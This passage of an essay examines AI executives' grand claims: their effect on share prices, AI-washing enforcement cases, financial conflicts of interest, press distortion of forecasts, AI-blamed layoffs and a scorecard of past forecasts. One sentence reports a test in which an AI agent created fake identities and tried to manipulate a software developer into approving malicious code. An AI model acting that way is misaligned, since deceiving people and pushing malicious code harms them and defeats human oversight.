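Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI, but he runs a company that can't cover its costs without investors. Hassabis has less need to persuade outsiders because Google's advertising business pays for DeepMind's research, though his employer sells AI and his drug company has raised money from investors.

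### Whether talking about AI moves share prices

The clearest precedent is from the dot-com boom. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied companies that changed their names to include ".com" or something similar. The companies' shares gained about 74% more than expected in the ten days around the announcement, whether or not the company did much business online.

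The evidence about AI is more mixed. Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang compared American companies by how many of their workers' tasks generative AI could do. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, shares in the most exposed companies outperformed shares in the least exposed by about 0.4% a day. Investors were reacting to what companies might gain from AI, so this gain is not evidence that executives can raise a share price by talking about AI.

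FactSet, a financial data firm, found that 306 S&P 500 companies mentioned AI on their earnings calls for the third quarter of 2025. Their shares had risen 13.9% on average since the start of the year, compared with 5.7% for companies that did not mention it. But most of that gain came before the calls, so the mentions can't have caused it. Technology companies were doing well and had more to say about AI.

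Andrews and Farboodi also ran their test on shares and found that neither the S&P 500 nor the chipmaker Nvidia moved much more around the 30 model releases than on random dates. Investors may have already priced in the releases. An executive's remark on a podcast contains less new information than a model that people can use, so it probably has little lasting effect on a large company's shares. Such remarks may matter more to private companies raising money, because their investors have fewer figures to check.

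### Cases against AI washing

Some companies overstate their use of AI, a practice known as AI washing. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, have brought several cases against such companies.

| Company | What it claimed | What regulators found | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, 2024 | Its AI used clients' personal data to choose investments | It had no such system | $225,000 |
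| Global Predictions, 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | It could not support the claim | $175,000 |
| DoNotPay, 2024–2025 | It sold "the world's first robot lawyer" | It had never tested its AI against a lawyer's work | $193,000 |
| Presto Automation, 2025 | Its AI took drive-through orders without people | Most orders needed human help | No fine |
| Nate, 2025 | Its AI completed online purchases | Contractors did it by hand, prosecutors allege | Fraud charges against the founder |

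The fines are small compared with the money such claims can bring in. Nate had raised over $42 million, though its automation rate was effectively zero, according to prosecutors. Presto paid no fine, partly because it was in financial trouble.

All five cases concern what a product could do at the time, which an investigator can check, and none concerns a forecast. American law protects listed companies' forecasts from many investor lawsuits if they come with proper warnings, and courts usually treat vague optimism as ordinary salesmanship. The largest claims about AI carry the least legal risk because they are the hardest to check. A company can get into legal trouble for saying its software took 95% of orders without human help, but an executive almost certainly can't for saying humanity has entered the singularity.

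### What a financial interest justifies inferring

Some of the people who made large claims about AI did not invent their views to sell shares. Good and Vinge wrote about runaway machine intelligence long before anyone had a plan to make money from it. Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in 2008, two years before he and Hassabis helped found DeepMind. Altman described superhuman machine intelligence as a threat to humanity's existence in early 2015, months before OpenAI began.

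Some people who agree with the executives have risked their own money. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasts are more extreme than most executives', refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep the shares. MacAskill and his partners have bet their own money on fast growth. Economists with nothing to sell also signed the July statement.

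This reply answers the charge of insincerity, but it supports less than it seems to. Legg and Altman believed early on that AI would eventually matter enormously, not that the singularity would arrive in 2026 or that growth would reach a particular rate. We should also expect founders of AI companies to be sincere, because people who doubted that AI would become powerful were less likely to start one. Many outsiders, such as the AI Futures Project, rely on the same evidence as the insiders.

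Some invented numbers illustrate how much a speaker's financial interest should matter. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 20% chance of being true. An executive with shares to sell would make the claim 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false, so hearing him make it should raise the reader's estimate only to 27%. A cautious outsider would make it 60% of the time if it were true and 5% if it were false, so hearing her make it should raise the estimate to 75%. Both statements raise the estimate, so a listener who becomes more sceptical of a claim just because the speaker profits from it has made a mistake.

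A financial interest is a reason to discount what a person says, but not to discount evidence that others can check. A proof that passes a proof checker is valid no matter who paid for the computing. A company's internal productivity survey should be discounted heavily, because the company chose the question, the respondents and whether to publish. The same goes for claims by critics with something to gain, including investors who have bet that AI shares will fall.

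Statements that go against the speaker's interest, such as Anthropic's warning that its code figures overstate its productivity gain, deserve extra weight. Anthropic's careful wording about faster progress in its public offering documents is also better evidence than a bolder claim on a podcast, because investors can sue over false statements of fact in those documents.

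## How large claims distort public discussion

News reports often leave out the conditions that AI executives attach to their claims, and people who dismiss the executives sometimes distort the evidence in the other direction. Forecasts have also been wrong in both directions, with Elon Musk repeatedly predicting human-level AI too early and expert panels underestimating how fast AI would improve at mathematics and software. Researchers have measured how the press covers AI and what different groups expect from it, but they have very little evidence on whether large claims change what people believe or do.

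### From a forecast to a headline

In August 2025, Hassabis told The Guardian that he expected AGI "maybe in the next five to 10 years". PC Gamer's *DeepMind CEO makes big brain claims* also quotes his condition that society would have to distribute the gains fairly. Crouse kept Hassabis's phrase "if we're given the time", but her opening sentence attributes the change to "generative AI". That term covers the chatbots and image generators people already use, so a forecast about a machine nobody had built became one about current products. Headlines can include such qualifications, as PC Gamer's did with "AGI", "could" and "maybe", though it was very long.

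In April 2026, Hassabis said he "sometimes" quantified AGI as ten times the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. The headline in The Decoder says AGI "will hit like ten industrial revolutions compressed into a single decade". That is a larger claim, because ten Industrial Revolutions in a row would make people far richer than a single gain ten times as large. The headline also leaves out caveats that appear in the article, including that AGI still needs several major advances, such as continuous learning and long-term planning.

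His line about the foothills changed more often:

| Source | Wording |
|---|---|
| Hassabis at Stanford, repeating what he had said (McDowell) | In ten years "we'll realize that we were standing in the foothills of the singularity now" |
| Albergotti, quoting him | "We're at the foothills of the singularity" |
| Digital Today's *Google DeepMind CEO says world at start of singularity, renews AGI vision* | The present could be seen as the "start of a singularity" |
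| Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) | Humanity is standing in the "foothills of the singularity" |
| Axios, August 2026, on AI's leading developers in general | They increasingly believe the singularity's "event horizon is already behind us" |

The change of tense matters less than it seems. Someone who expects to look back on 2026 as the foothills presumably thinks it is the foothills now, and Hassabis told Albergotti that by the singularity he meant "the era that we're in". The last row shows a larger change. Axios applied Altman's image of the event horizon to the whole group, although Hassabis had made a weaker claim and Amodei avoids the word "singularity".

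Hassabis also drops his own conditions. At Stanford he complained that some of his peers were "way too certain", and suggested that they might have other motives for some of their messaging, such as raising money. Later in the same conversation, he said he had told sceptical economists that "it's 10 times the Industrial Revolution" and that they should start planning for it.

Research summaries can also leave out conditions. *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of a regular survey of AI experts, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI writing prize-worthy novels and finding cures for cancer by itself. A reader objected that this misreported the answers because the summary omitted the question's framing.

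### Who gets quoted

The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* describes a 2018 study of eight months of reporting in six British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives from industry. A third relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice as many as relied on academics and six times as many as relied on government.

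The New York Times leaned further towards industry, according to Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*. Of the people it quoted, 67% worked for commercial technology companies. The newspaper typically treated insiders as the experts on what a technology could do and outsiders as sceptics, regardless of what the outsiders said.

AI insiders often know best what a model can do, but they have no such advantage in predicting its effects on an economy. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that people disagree about AGI's effects largely because they hold different views of history and technological change, and that technical knowledge can't settle those differences.

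Coverage that relies on industry sources isn't always favorable. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) analyzed three leading American dailies and found a cautious tone, with more attention to everyday uses than to speculative futures. The tone was more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors. Danish coverage was more positive than the American coverage. Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) rated 47% of 498 articles about AI in companies as positive and 32% as neutral.

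In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) asked whether American caution is really about AI. They used two language models to identify the tone and lesson of 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 about other subjects, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East.

| Chance that an article is negative | North America | Other regions |
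|---|---|---|
| Articles about AI | 33% | 13–15% |
| Other articles | 41% | 15–25% |

North American outlets were less negative about AI than about other subjects. Their AI stories were 15 percentage points more likely than those elsewhere to carry a cautionary lesson, but the gap shrank to 5 points once Piper and Pearman allowed for tone. Most of the extra caution seems to come from a general habit of negative reporting. The two language models agreed only modestly on which lessons were most common, and the data end before anyone announced that the singularity had arrived.

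These studies measure who speaks and in what tone, not whether reporters check what companies tell them. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, concludes from earlier research that reporters often take claims at face value. The researcher Felix Simon makes the same criticism in Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*. Both know the field, but there seems to be no good figure for how often reporters check. Researchers could estimate it by collecting a few hundred company claims from news articles and recording how many the reporters checked against an independent source.

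### Warnings that also advertise

Investors who hear that AI could end the world also hear that AI is extremely powerful. Crouse writes that AI companies have successfully marketed their projects as both world-changing and potentially world-ending. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen, quoted by Fisher and Severini, called some of those who warn about AI "self-interested opportunists" who would profit if regulation kept new competitors out. Andreessen has an interest as well, because he funds start-ups that such regulation might hold back.

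Nobody can observe a company's motives, but it is possible to check whether the company benefits from its warnings. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* examined 12,000 articles from 2025. OpenAI received 22% of the coverage of AI companies and Anthropic 4%, although Anthropic presents itself as the company most concerned with safety. That stance did not win it much more favorable coverage either. But Anthropic's products were less widely known than ChatGPT, and it might have received even less attention without its warnings.

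Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how the technology is developed and used, compared with 43% who trusted independent experts, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey*. If the warnings were meant to win public trust, they have not done so. They might still impress investors, whose views the survey did not report separately.

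Some warnings come from people who give something up to make them, or who have nothing to sell. In May 2023, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton left Google over his fears about AI and signed a public statement that AI could cause human extinction. In August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, revealed that an Anthropic agent had created fake identities and tried to manipulate a real software developer into approving malicious code during an unusually permissive test, Axios reported. Such a story may benefit a company by making its AI seem powerful, but that doesn't make the danger less real.

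Headlines can also make a statement sound like a warning. *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* (Ma, 2026) reports Musk's post about "the very early stages of the singularity". Musk had followed that phrase with a remark about how little of the Sun's power people use, which does not read as a warning.

### Layoffs blamed on AI

Companies may call job cuts "AI-related" because AI has made the jobs redundant or because the cuts free up money to spend on AI, as Bussewitz (2026) points out in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants*. In the second case, AI may not have replaced anyone.

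Some companies have reversed course. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, began recruiting human customer service staff again in 2025, after its chief executive acknowledged that it had gone too far in cutting costs with a chatbot. Marcus calls this pattern "the Klarna Effect".

Ford is the other famous example, and people who cite it often get it wrong. In June 2026 the company said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers because AI tools for quality control had disappointed it. SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026) adds that this took three years and that many of the engineers, though not all, were former employees. Illingworth (2026), in *The Work AI Handed Back*, writes that Ford let go of its veteran engineers and then put 350 "of them" back on quality, but Ford had not fired all 350. Charles Poon, a vice president, admitted that the company had mistakenly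 expected AI and a list of design requirements to produce high quality. Ford still told Bussewitz that AI was an important part of its improvement.

The surveys on rehiring are hard to believe or to compare. SHL, a company that sells employment tests, surveyed 2,036 employed adults in the United States and Britain. SmarterArticles reports that 19.1% of the Americans said AI had replaced them and their employer had later asked them back. That share of the roughly 160 million American jobs would be about 30 million people. Only 2% of American firms told the Census Bureau early in 2026 that AI had reduced their employment over six months. Many respondents probably meant something milder, such as losing part of their job to AI for a while, or answered carelessly.

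Edison reports in *The AI Layoff Experiment Is Backfiring* that 19% of American workers replaced by AI were asked to return. That is a much smaller claim than 19% of all American workers. If AI had replaced a million workers, 190,000 would have been asked to return.

TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* says that in some studies about a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some of them or regretted the decision. Stan (2026), in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced, and paying them less*, cites the research firm Forrester, which puts regret alone at 55%. Forrester also expects employers to reverse half of these layoffs quietly, by hiring abroad or at lower pay. Employers who regret a layoff haven't necessarily reversed it, so these figures don't give a rate of rehiring, which, as Bussewitz says, "is hard to know".

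AI's main effect on jobs may be that companies hire fewer people. Stories about layoffs and rehiring would both miss this, because a job that a company never advertises doesn't make the news. In 66 interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but less hiring. Anthropic has a reason to prefer that answer, and its customers are not typical firms, but small businesses also report more skipped hires than layoffs.

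### Scoring the forecasts

Marcus advises readers not to take the executives seriously, partly because outlandish claims are now "practically in the job description". His complaint about "CEO said a thing" journalism is fair, since repeating a claim doesn't test it. But anyone who dismisses every large claim as marketing will also dismiss the correct ones, such as Altman's 2025 forecast about novel insights. According to Fisher and Severini, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the US Congress in 2024 that policy discussions often treated AGI as a pipe dream or "a marketing ploy", while the companies' engineers pursued it in earnest.

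Selective examples can easily make either side look foolish, so the table follows a rule. It includes a forecast only if a named person or group said what AI would be able to do and by when, and enough has happened to judge whether they were right. This excludes Hassabis's date for AGI and Marcus's bet with Brundage, which are still unresolved.

Two of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first, which is about the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematics problems that include the Riemann hypothesis. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute) gives the second, which is about METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Forecasting Research Institute) quotes Nate Silver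 and Tyler Cowen, who disagreed about when AI would match the best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems.

| Forecast | Made | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk: Teslas will drive themselves by year's end | Every year, 2019–2025 | Tesla's robotaxis still needed safety monitors in early 2026 (Electrek) | Too early, seven times |
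| Musk: AI smarter than any one person by about the end of 2025 | April 2024 | The best models still failed most freelance projects in July 2026 | Too early |
| Altman: AI finds novel insights in 2026 | June 2025 | New results in mathematics | Right |
| Cowen: AI matches top forecasters in 1–2 years | 2025 | Tie in summer 2026 | Right |
| Silver: the same in 10–15 years | 2025 | Tie in summer 2026 | Too late |
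| LEAP experts: 60% chance that AI solves or substantially helps solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 | November 2025 | AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Probably too cautious |
| Cotra: longest 50% time horizon of about 24 hours at the end of 2026 | January 2026 | About 40 hours by November | Too low, but near the top of her range |
| LEAP experts: longest 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May, 26.7 by September on Naam's estimate | Too low |
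| AI Futures Project's model: under 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up in AI progress by November | August 2026 | About 1.7-fold on the group's own estimate | Too low |

A single event can't prove that a 60% forecast was wrong. But the event happened in the first year, and if the chance had been the same every year, a 60% chance by 2040 would mean only about a 6% chance in that year.

If Musk's self-driving promises count as one forecast, two forecasts were too optimistic, two were right and five were too cautious. Most of the cautious forecasters were not sceptics, and several missed the same burst of progress, so the five errors aren't independent. People also tend to quote striking forecasts, so these nine are a poor sample of all the predictions made.

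The errors differ more in kind than in number. Forecasters mostly underestimated AI on tasks with clear answers, such as proofs and software tests. Musk overestimated it on driving in traffic and on general intelligence, both of which require an AI to handle situations nobody specified. Capability tests show the same divide. None of the nine forecasts concerns economic growth, so although the optimists were right about mathematics, they don't yet have a track record on GDP.

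How people revise their forecasts is also informative. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* shows that researchers at the AI Futures Project moved their dates later during 2025, and that two of them moved their dates earlier again in 2026. Changes in both directions suggest that they were responding to evidence. Electrek notes that Musk's date for AGI slipped from 2025 to 2026 when 2025 ended without it, and the new deadline is less than four weeks away.

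### What different groups expect

In August 2026, Anthropic asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results, and a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the averages for working hours and the growth rates.

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
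| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of their own working hours AI could cover by 2030 | 28% of workers' hours | 75% |
| Say AI cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
| US GDP growth in 2030 implied by the median answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

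Sacher and colleagues calculated those growth rates by feeding the respondents' answers into Anthropic's economic model. The respondents did not predict the rates themselves. The staff's median was above even the model's extreme scenario. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, AI company employees who were asked directly about growth gave a median of only 2.5% a year, so the 17.1% reflects the model as well as what the staff believe.

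LEAP's members expect slower progress. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them about an AI that could outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such an AI existed before 2100. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, and that of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, was 2047. Together, the experts' two answers imply a chance of about 40% by 2050. Hassabis expects AGI around 2030, though he defines it by cognitive abilities, with no limit on cost.

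Even so, the panel's experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would match that of electricity, and another 35% that it would be larger, on the scale of farming or the rise of humans.

Experts and the American public disagree about whether AI's effect on jobs will be good and how fast it will come. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 73% of experts but 23% of the American public are positive about AI's effect on jobs. Experts expect generative AI to assist with 80% of American work hours by 2030, while the public expects 10%.

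None of these gaps shows who is misled. Anthropic's staff see models before the public does, but they also own shares and chose to work at an AI company. Many of them work on software, where AI helps most, so they could be right about their own jobs and wrong about a nurse's or a plumber's. Staff and the public largely agree about what AI can do now, so public ignorance of current systems is unlikely to explain the gaps. In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect more unemployment. The groups differ mainly in how capable they expect AI to be and how much time they expect it to save, and the results for 2030 will show which group was closer.

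### Whether claims change what people do

American opinion about AI hardly changed between 2025 and 2026. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, and 9% were more excited than concerned. A year earlier the figures were 50% and 10%, and the margin of error is 1.8 points. Between the two surveys, Musk announced the singularity and Hassabis made his remark about the foothills. Other news could have offset any effect, so the comparison can't show that claims like these have no influence.

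Experts who answered a Forecasting Research Institute survey twice, nine months apart, raised their forecast for AI by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale of technological importance. Superforecasters raised theirs by 0.39 points, and the public raised theirs by only 0.07. But the experts and superforecasters had also seen nine months of real progress, so their revisions are not evidence that hype swayed them.

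A simple experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers could show some people Hassabis's full statement, others only the headline, and a third group neither, then ask all of them what growth they expect. No one seems to have run such an experiment.

Evidence on career choices is missing as well. Job loss was the most common fear about AI in Anthropic's survey, shared by 64% of Americans, but people may fear it because of layoffs they have seen. Even if large claims caused the fear, that would not show that they led anyone to choose a different degree or occupation. The nearest evidence on investment is that share prices barely reacted to new models, but this does not show how they react to talk about those models.

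In late May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement that Hinton signed. Less than two weeks later, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed steps towards global governance of AI. He cited the developers' warnings and said "we must take those warnings seriously". The statement plainly influenced how he argued for the proposals, though he might have made them anyway.

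Large claims may also affect the companies that make them. Fisher and Severini argue that people who believe AGI is coming feel pressure to build it first, which could help make the belief come true. At Stanford, Hassabis described that pressure as a prisoners' dilemma, in which any laboratory that takes longer to make a system safe gives the others an advantage. It is unknown how much of the race comes from such beliefs and how much comes from companies already competing for revenue.
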